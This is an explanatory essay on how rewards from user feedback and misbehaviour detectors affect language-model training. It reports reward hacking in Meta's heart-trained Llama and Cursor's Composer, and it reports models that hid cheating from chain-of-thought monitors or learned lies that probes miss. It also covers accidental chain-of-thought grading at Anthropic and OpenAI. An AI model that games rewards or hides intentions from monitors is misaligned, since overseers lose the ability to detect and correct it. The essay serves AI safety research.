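OpenAI did some of this quickly. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts that could elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the chat model's responses were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users. These comparisons use the version of GPT-4o then in service, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

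The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also produced the test results. If it did, the test wasn't an independent check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe two outside evaluations that add a little evidence, one by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists and the other by a laboratory at MIT. Both evaluations found GPT-5 better than its predecessor at handling mental health problems, but handling those problems well is only related to avoiding sycophancy, not the same thing.

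OpenAI then concentrated on the most serious cases. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it reports that the update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results from simulated conversations on both topics and on self-harm, and says the company also checked for these problems in online experiments. The card's safety section gives no score for sycophancy.

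OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's new default models that August, doesn't include one either. It does describe the kind of conflict that OpenAI had promised to handle differently. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in online tests, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

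That decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The online tests measured bad responses instead of user approval, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the version from May. But OpenAI had again released a model based on an online test after another check had indicated a problem. The reliability of the online result also depends on how well the test detects rare failures.

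This makes it hard to say whether ordinary sycophancy kept falling after GPT-5. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Chatbots in general still side with their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that, in conversations about choices between a higher and a lower option, a baseline chatbot was 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise considerations in favor of the higher one if the user was leaning that way.

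OpenAI has continued to train on user signals. GPT-5 used a router to choose between its models, and OpenAI continuously trained that router on data that included users' preferences and how often they switched models. The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

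### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published the reward weights that OpenAI left out. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that Meta AI chatbot users can attach to a message. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it.

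Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so Han and colleagues couldn't use the reactions directly as rewards. Instead, they trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, using a million examples in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Three versions of the policy differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

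| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version easily scored best on hearts, but it was also the one that gamed the reward. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version said goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in several consecutive turns. Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

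The A/B test confirmed that training had increased hearts, as intended. The harm showed up only in the helpfulness score and when people read the responses. Part of the fall in helpfulness may just be missed improvement, because a run that focuses more on hearts focuses less on helpfulness, which is how Han and colleagues explain it.

The researchers saw no visible reward hacking in the moderate version and preferred its balance between hearts and helpfulness. But the share of responses with "bye" had already nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1, so counting that word would have given an early warning. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval treats every prompt as independent even though many came from the same users, so the true range is probably wider.

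Han and colleagues also propose using the hearts reward model as a release gate. Across ten earlier models, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. None of those models had trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that the gate would stay accurate for one that had. Han and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly accurate gate would only predict approval, and they recommend combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a goodbye earns the reward when the user is really leaving.

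### Cursor's five-hour loop

A signal based on users' behaviour may be harder to raise with flattery than one based on hearts or thumbs-ups. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on programmers' responses to it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its own benchmarks and releases the new version only if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the model being trained.

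In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error. They also don't list everything in the reward, which certainly included edits, so it's hard to know how independent these measures are of it.

Composer found at least two ways to game the reward, both of which avoided penalties instead of earning praise:

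- Cursor had discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

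The first exploit is possible even though discarded examples are never rewarded. Each penalty for an honest failure makes that response less likely and shifts probability to other responses. These can include broken calls, which training never penalizes.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a task complain when the model cheats, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, where a user often finds out within an hour that something doesn't work. User complaints offer much less protection against flattery, because the users who supply the reward may enjoy being flattered.

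## What happens when a misbehaviour detector becomes part of the reward?

A misbehaviour detector lowers the reward when it finds signs of cheating, lying or other conduct the developer wants to stop. It may be a language model that reads the reasoning and actions of the model being trained, or a probe that reads that model's internal activity. The model being trained can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses, and the detector scores both the same. Experiments have produced both results, sometimes when only one setting was changed.

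### OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment. The researchers were training a reasoning model of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks, where it had to make all the unit tests pass in a partly finished code repository. Sometimes the model subverted the tests instead, and it often stated the plan in its chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers prompted GPT-4o to read the rollouts and flag cheating, and it was far more effective when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

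The researchers then added a monitor's verdict to the reward, so a rollout lost points whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), they used a task with a deliberate weak spot, where they could easily identify cheating without the monitor.

The penalised model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, and it solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at a fairly high rate, and the monitor missed almost all of it, so a developer relying only on the monitor would have thought cheating had nearly disappeared. Early in training, the penalty made the model more capable and didn't increase cheating. The undetected cheating appeared later, so a short pilot run would have looked like a success.

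OpenAI therefore recommends that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. A company that wants to show users a version that complies with its policies can have a separate model summarise the reasoning. OpenAI accepts that light pressure can improve a model, but urges extreme caution because it is hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intentions.

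### What the monitor couldn't see

In the penalty experiment, the monitor read only the model's reasoning, not the code it then wrote, because the researchers wanted to study the effect of pressure on reasoning in isolation. In a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, Josh Levy objected that the model could easily remove the signs of cheating from its reasoning and keep cheating in its actions. Levy thinks the model would almost certainly have solved the tasks honestly if its actions had also been monitored. He concedes that monitoring actions may not work everywhere, since an action can be just a decision at the end of a long chain of reasoning, which gives a monitor little to judge.

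An Anthropic study, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, partly supports Levy. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, into code without alerting a monitor. One monitor saw only the finished code, and a second also saw the model's reasoning. When trained against either monitor alone, the model learned to use its reasoning to get backdoors through. When trained against both, it couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without setting off the second monitor.

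Two monitors therefore worked better than one, but the second wasn't enough by itself, even though it already had the full record that Levy asks for. The comparison with OpenAI's experiment isn't exact, because Anthropic rewarded the backdoors directly, while OpenAI's model could have earned its reward by fixing the code. So Levy's prediction remains plausible for OpenAI's experiment.

Even if Levy is right, reading actions can't fully make up for reasoning that has stopped being informative. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI found that monitors reading only the chain of thought did significantly better than those reading only actions and final answers.

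### Penalties from imperfect monitors

*Steering RL Training*, an independent project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, compared monitors of different accuracy on one task. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems with its reasoning mode switched off. A loophole let the model replace the function that checked its answers. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO with no monitor, it passed by exploiting the loophole 79% of the time.

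The researchers then subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, from every answer that a monitor flagged. They ran each version three times:

| Monitor behind the penalty | Accuracy during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real test results | 100% | About 0% hacking |
| Real test results with some verdicts flipped | 90% | 15% hacking on average; one run of three learned to hack |
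| Probe on internal activity | 80% | 0% hacking |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | Some protection, but weaker coding |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts missed hacks and false alarms together. Haiku was wrong about half the time but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Its false alarms mainly made the model worse at coding, since training penalised good answers too. Nobody knows why the probe did better than a more accurate monitor. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking. With three runs per version, the difference could also be luck.

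In the failed run with the 90% monitor, penalised hacks still earned more on average than other answers. Suppose that passing the tests adds 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest answers. Hacks then earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. If the problems are so hard that only 5% of honest attempts succeed, honest answers earn 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so training favours hacking. Doubling the penalty makes training favour honest answers, because hacks then average −0.8 and honest answers −0.15.

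No penalty, however large, lowers the reward for a hack that the monitor misses. If the misses follow a pattern, training can reinforce hacks that fit it, and the monitor's catch rate then falls. In the runs where the model learned to hack, monitor accuracy dropped by about 16 points from start to end. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose. This looks like adaptation to the monitor, but there were too few runs with hacking to be sure.

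They also tried screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the update instead of penalising them. Four screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one run that used a penalty. Screening does not directly make flagged answers less likely, the same weakness Cursor found when it discarded broken tool calls. Screening damaged coding ability less than the penalty did at the same monitor accuracy, though the difference was only about 2%.

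### How good does a lie detector have to be?

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, is the most systematic test. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with one true reply and one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the prompt includes a log of an incident. One reply reports the incident and the other denies it.

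They trained their detector, a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, on 5% of the examples. It affected training only through the preference labels. Simulated labellers gave a true reply 1 point, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. These labellers stand in for human raters who like a reassuring falsehood unless something alerts them to it. Cundy and Gleave used the labels to train the model, either with DPO or with GRPO and a reward model. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained models lied, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

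| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, lying rose abruptly as the detector got worse. Once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their replies. Under DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also applies that 25% figure to GRPO with strong detectors or strong KL penalties, but Cundy and Gleave give it only for DPO.

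The point values make the GRPO result more striking. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. That is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore make honesty score higher on average, unless the model learns which lies the detector misses. The GRPO models did learn this, and they evaded the detector used in their training nearly every time. GRPO lets a model try many replies and learn which score well, whereas DPO gives it one fixed pair of replies per prompt. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this makes it much harder for a model trained with DPO to learn what the detector misses.

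DPO has a drawback, since methods that let a model learn from its own outputs usually produce better models. GRPO with the 95% detector also produced a more honest model than DPO with the 82% detector.

A developer can raise the catch rate by accepting more false alarms. When Cundy and Gleave aimed for false alarms on 0.1% of true replies, the detector caught about 68% of lies. At 1%, it caught about 91%. For 100,000 true replies, the higher false alarm rate means about 1,000 needless reviews instead of 100, which seems worthwhile to get the catch rate above the threshold where training leads to honesty.

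The KL penalty also mattered, but much less with the detector that caught 91% of lies than with the one that caught about 68%. With the weaker detector, about 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty coefficient was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as the coefficient rose.

In the run with the 57% detector, many lies scored just below the threshold for a flag but well above typical true replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, DPO or similar methods, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor kept out of training.

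These thresholds probably won't carry over exactly to other models. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, all the models had already been trained to be honest, and the labellers followed a simple rule. GRPO generally produced more lying when the reward model was better at predicting the labels, which is a bad sign for large laboratories with very good reward models. But lies are also easier to detect from the internal activity of larger models, so scale could either increase or reduce lying.

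### Cheating that arises by itself

Cundy and Gleave rewarded undetected lies by design. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), also from FAR.AI, examines a case closer to ordinary training. A model has to write code that passes tests, and it learns to cheat by hardcoding the expected answers. The reward includes a penalty based on a deception probe.

The study distinguishes two ways a model can remain deceptive without triggering the probe. First, the model's internal activity can change so that deceptive text no longer triggers the probe. This happened as a side effect of reinforcement learning, with or without the penalty. FAR.AI's newsletter *The Deception Problem* (2026) describes it as a change of opinion, in which models that learn to cheat this way come to treat the cheating as honest. Second, the model can write different deceptive text that the probe doesn't flag, which is the only one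 of the two changes that the penalty encouraged.

This fits how policy-gradient methods such as GRPO work. The probe's reading changes the score of a finished text, but the update doesn't directly reward the model for producing the same text with different internal activity. It would if the developer let the update pass backwards through the probe, which *Steering RL Training* deliberately avoided.

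The finding complicates the advice to keep probes out of training so that they stay reliable. A probe can stop working even if it was never in the reward, because training on other signals changes the internal activations it reads. Developers who keep a probe out of training still need to check it again on labelled outputs from the new model. The finding also suggests that a probe penalty may do less harm to a model's internals than critics fear.

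A strong enough KL penalty combined with a large enough detector penalty could produce honest models, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. But a strong KL penalty also limits how much the model can learn about everything else. Cundy and Gleave's default coefficient was 0.1, while DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1. These aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but Cundy and Gleave doubt whether penalties like theirs are practical for the largest reasoning models.

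### Predicting the effect on reasoning

A developer would like to know before training whether a reward will make a model's reasoning less informative. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, propose a way to find out. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward shapes the work the model has to do to reach an answer, while the reasoning reward shapes what it writes along the way. The developer then asks whether reasoning that scores well can also be an accurate account of the work that scores well. There are three possible answers:

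- **In conflict:** it can't. An example is a coding task with tests that the model can cheat, plus a penalty for reasoning about cheating. The framework predicts that the reasoning will become less informative.
- **Orthogonal:** some reasoning can do both. If the developer rewards reasoning in capital letters, the model can still write out a plan to cheat, in capitals. The framework predicts no effect.
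- **Aligned:** writing high-scoring reasoning makes the model do work that improves its answer. An example is a reward for sound steps in a derivation and a penalty for flawed ones. The framework predicts more informative reasoning.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, in which the model had to either track a series of coin flips or insert a backdoor into code. A monitor looked for reasoning about the coin or the backdoor. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds. This supports the framework's main warning. It gives weaker support to the prediction that aligned rewards make reasoning more informative, because monitorability can stay high without improving.

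One of the conflicting rewards penalised long reasoning in the coin-flip task. It made the model abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer tell for certain what the model was tracking. Developers have an ordinary reason to want shorter reasoning, because every token costs money, so a signal unrelated to misbehaviour can also damage monitoring.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues think this explains why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability. If they are right, a longer run could reduce monitorability even when a short or gentle one shows no loss.

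To use the framework, a developer has to know what earns a high output reward. A penalty for reasoning about cheating is in conflict with the output reward if the tests have a loophole that earns more reward than honest work. If the tests are sound, the same penalty may do no harm. Developers tend to add such a penalty because they suspect loopholes they haven't found, which is when they can be least certain whether it is in conflict. They can make a conflict less likely by repairing the tests first.

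The two rewards are also less separate than they appear. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still make reasoning less informative, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make the output that follows more likely to look safe, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem. Levy's preferred monitor, which reads reasoning and actions together, doesn't fit neatly into either half of the reward.

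### Should developers ever train on detectors?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz turns this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on the tools they use to find that out, because they need those tools to discover misbehaviour. He describes a typical progression in which the model is caught cheating, then stops, then learns to cheat without getting caught.

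Mowshowitz acknowledges that the rule is difficult to follow strictly. If a monitor reveals a loophole and the developer closes it, the monitor has influenced training. Closing only the loopholes that a monitor can detect might gradually steer a model towards those it can't, although OpenAI had found no evidence of this. The output-supervision study shows that training on outputs isn't entirely safe for the reasoning either. The researcher John Wentworth also objects to training against detectors of bad outputs, a position that would rule out much of ordinary post-training. Developers can still control how much pressure they put on each source of information.

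Nanda, who is often cited on the other side, says in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that failing to research such methods would be a clear mistake, but that he doesn't know whether using them on frontier models would be a net benefit. He calls the research a longer-term bet because the methods would be very awkward to add to current training systems. He thinks that if a developer trains against a frozen probe, a new probe can probably still find the misbehaviour afterwards. Retraining the probe every 100 steps would probably suppress misbehaviour more effectively, but it might also produce a model whose internal activity no probe can easily read.

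*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes the bolder suggestion that developers may safely train on strong and diverse detectors, based mainly on Anthropic's experiment with two monitors, the two FAR.AI studies and Levy's objection. Together, these show that the relative sizes of Yudkowsky's two effects can vary widely and that evasion isn't inevitable. A model trained with GRPO against a detector that caught 95% of lies ended up mostly honest.

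But in these experiments the researchers could identify misbehaviour without relying on the detector in the reward. Cundy and Gleave knew which replies were false, and *Steering RL Training* had the real test results. A developer who needs a detector usually has no such check for the misbehaviour that matters most, so can't be sure whether the detector catches 95% of cases or 57%. The catch rate can also fall during training. The more hopeful results for lie detectors and probes come mostly from small models, while OpenAI's clearest failure involved a frontier-class reasoning model.

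The evidence supports different policies for different detectors. Reasoning is the most useful thing a monitor can read, so developers have the most to lose by training on it. Both OpenAI's experiment and Kaufmann and colleagues' framework predict trouble when a model is penalised for reasoning about cheating. For now, Mowshowitz's rule is a sensible default for reasoning. The case against probe penalties is weaker, provided that the developer can measure the catch rate on fresh examples and has another check in reserve. Discarding a model that fails a check, as MacDermott proposes, avoids the problem but requires another training run.

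*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests an alternative to penalising the misbehaviour a detector finds. Developers would have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from that description, and train the model to follow the principle. This is also meant to discourage versions of the behaviour that the detector can't see, but the essay offers no experiment comparing it with a plain penalty. Its author is more willing to train away careless work and reward hacking than scheming, in which a model deliberately works against its developers. If a detector catches a model scheming, developers should probably not deploy that model, according to the essay.

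## What happens when a grader sees reasoning it was not meant to see?

A developer can train on a model's chain of thought by accident. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that errors had let graders read reasoning that the companies meant to keep out of the reward. Developers can't run any of the trials described earlier on a signal that enters training this way, because they don't know it is there.

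### How the reasoning gets in

A training system usually keeps a rollout's prompt, reasoning, tool calls and final answer together. If the grader is supposed to judge only the answer, code has to remove the reasoning first. A large run draws tasks from many environments, each of which may have its own scoring code, and any of them can send the grader the whole transcript by mistake.

A grader can react to reasoning it sees even if its instructions never mention the reasoning. Suppose a grader scores financial summaries, and four rollouts contain the same invented sales figure. In one of them, the model writes in its reasoning that it couldn't find the figure and will make one up. A grader that sees only the summaries gives all four the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning marks down the rollout with the admission. Training then makes the admission less likely but doesn't discourage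 inventing the figure, because all four rollouts did that.

A grader can have access to a model's reasoning without the reasoning affecting the score. For example, a verifier that receives the whole transcript but compares only the final number with a known result will give the same score whatever the reasoning contains. The percentages the companies have published count rollouts in which the scoring code or grader had access to the reasoning, so they are upper limits on how often the reasoning changed a score.

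### What the companies disclosed

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported the largest figure, for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. A technical error let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases that code included preference models. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has applied the 8% to all three models, but Anthropic gives it only for Mythos Preview.

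An earlier, separate error had also affected Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in February, reported that the reward had taken reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Two months after publishing the card, Anthropic disclosed the much larger error, which it apparently hadn't found before release despite finding the first.

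Anthropic had a policy against training on the chain of thought, and in December 2025 it added a paragraph to its Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it was continuing to refrain from doing so (Anthropic, 2025). The policy seems to have been less clear a few models earlier. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes Claude Opus 4 among the incidents, but attributes that case to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. Anthropic later wrote that preparing a risk report on Opus 4, and having it reviewed by an internal team and the evaluation nonprofit METR, had supported changes to training meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

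According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that reasoning had also leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring that below 0.1%.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It discovered this by scanning past runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. Redwood Research had praised OpenAI in an earlier post about Anthropic for seemingly avoiding this mistake, which shows how hard it is to detect a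 leak from outside the company.

### Looking for damage at Anthropic

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It did test recent models for one kind of damage, hidden codes in the reasoning text. For Opus 4.6, it trained one copy of the base model on the reasoning from 11,000 maths transcripts and another on a paraphrase of that reasoning. Paraphrasing would have erased most information hidden in word choice or punctuation, yet the two copies did about equally well on a competition maths test, so the model probably wasn't relying on a code. But a leak like the one described above would train a model to leave things out, which paraphrasing can't reveal.

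Another Anthropic test, SHADE-Arena, is closer to the concern. In it, a model must complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Among transcripts with long reasoning, the share in which the model succeeded undetected rose from about 0% to 3.8% with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the leak plausibly had some effect on this ability, but the newer models are also more capable in general. Models in the test are also told to keep the task secret, so it measures how well they can control their reasoning more than how often they would choose to hide something.

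Anthropic could learn more by comparing task areas. The leak affected only three of them, so if it damaged the reasoning, the effect might be larger in an affected area such as office work than in ordinary programming. A reader of Redwood's post raised this possibility, but Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models, but that the accidental leaks aren't the main cause. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer itself. If so, ordinary training on answers would also shape the reasoning.

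### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI investigated its own leak in three ways. It first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts, so on average, showing a grader the reasoning made no more difference than rewording its prompt.

OpenAI also looked at a monitorability score based on the tests it introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI reran the training and found that the score was unaffected. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model built for long reasoning, because OpenAI did not rerun its training. A loss caused by the leak could in principle have been offset by a gain from something else.

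In the third set of tests, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, for example to make it sound more confident, and checked how much training it took to change it. None of the amounts it tried changed the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the leak had affected in any released model. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, a model did learn to hide its plans to cheat, but there a monitor penalised the plans directly, whereas in the accidental case the reasoning was only part of what the grader read.

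OpenAI concluded that the leak was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research, which saw an early draft, mostly agreed.

### An effect too small to measure

Redwood's main reservation is that these tests could miss a weak effect that still matters over a very large run. Suppose two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of rollouts because their prompts differ. If access to the reasoning changed the score on another 1%, OpenAI's comparison might not show it. That 1% could still matter more in training than the 3%. Disagreements caused by the prompts may be unrelated to what the model admits in its reasoning, so their effects on admissions would tend to cancel out, while a grader that scores admissions lower would consistently discourage them.

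How much this matters depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. The affected grader would have scored 150 billion of them, and if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the rollouts with changed scores would contain 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks it plausible that this is still more reinforcement learning than researchers used in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability.

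In Redwood's example of what such pressure might do, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the score only in those rollouts. That is 1.5 rollouts in 100,000 over the whole run. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is an arithmetic slip.) If the average rollout had 10,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, the run would contain a billion rollouts, and 15,000 of them would mention the goal. The model could learn to stop mentioning it and otherwise reason as before, so the monitorability score would not change.

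Redwood assumes that weak pressure changes the reasoning in proportion to the pressure's strength and the number of rollouts. If the reasoning's effect on scores is a ten-thousandth of their total variation, a million rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as 100 rollouts in which it fully determined the score. Theory predicts this for the simplest policy-gradient methods with small updates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

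But if OpenAI's algorithm rescales rewards as GRPO does, a weak effect could become much stronger on prompts where the rollouts would otherwise tie. When 15 of 16 rollouts get the same score and the other loses 0.1 points for an admission in its reasoning, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it had lost a full point.

There are good reasons to doubt Redwood's scenario. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought it was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood accepts that people or models reading the rollouts might well have noticed alarming goals that appeared at a rate of 0.1%. They could more easily have missed something milder. OpenAI's deliberate-pressure experiments are compelling for the properties they measured, but training may change rare admissions at a different speed from confidence. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with something closer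 to a rare admission, which seems the most useful next test.

Even in this scenario, a monitor might catch most harmful actions. The model would have learned not to volunteer a remark, but it would probably still reveal its plan in its reasoning when it tried to do damage. The greater loss would be that researchers would no longer see an early sign of misalignment. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the leak suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things.

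Redwood judges that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models, which is different from an 80% chance that the models are unharmed. The figure is one reviewer's judgement and depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the case very reasonable if the missing details are favourable, but not at all convincing to someone who suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

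The judgement seems fair for general monitorability, because a large effect should have shown up in at least one of the tests. There is much less published evidence on rare admissions.

### Effects that outlast the error

Fixing the code doesn't necessarily undo the effect, because developers often start training a new model by having it imitate transcripts from older ones. Opus 4.6 learned to reason largely from Opus 4.5's transcripts. Anthropic says Mythos Preview descends from models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a leak taught one model to leave something out of its reasoning, its successors could learn the same habit even if no grader ever read theirs.

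Redwood Research thinks this inheritance, and the spillover from training on outputs, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, so it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on leaks. Those priorities are sensible, but leaks are much easier to prevent than inheritance or spillover.

### Checking what each grader reads

The simplest check is to read what the graders receive. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function. It thinks this would probably have exposed the 8% leak, as long as the person reading the samples knew that they shouldn't contain reasoning. The table shows how likely 100 random rollouts are to include at least one affected by a leak.

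| Case | Share of rollouts affected | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% (a minimum) | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Anthropic's new target | 0.1% (a maximum) | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | 0.01% (a maximum) | 1% |

Somebody would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen rollouts to have a 95% chance of finding a leak that affects 0.01% of them. Reading one rollout from each environment is more efficient. It would reveal any mistake in an environment's code that exposes the reasoning every time, however rarely that environment appears in the run. A program could also search every grader's input for passages copied from the reasoning, to catch leaks that occur only under certain conditions.

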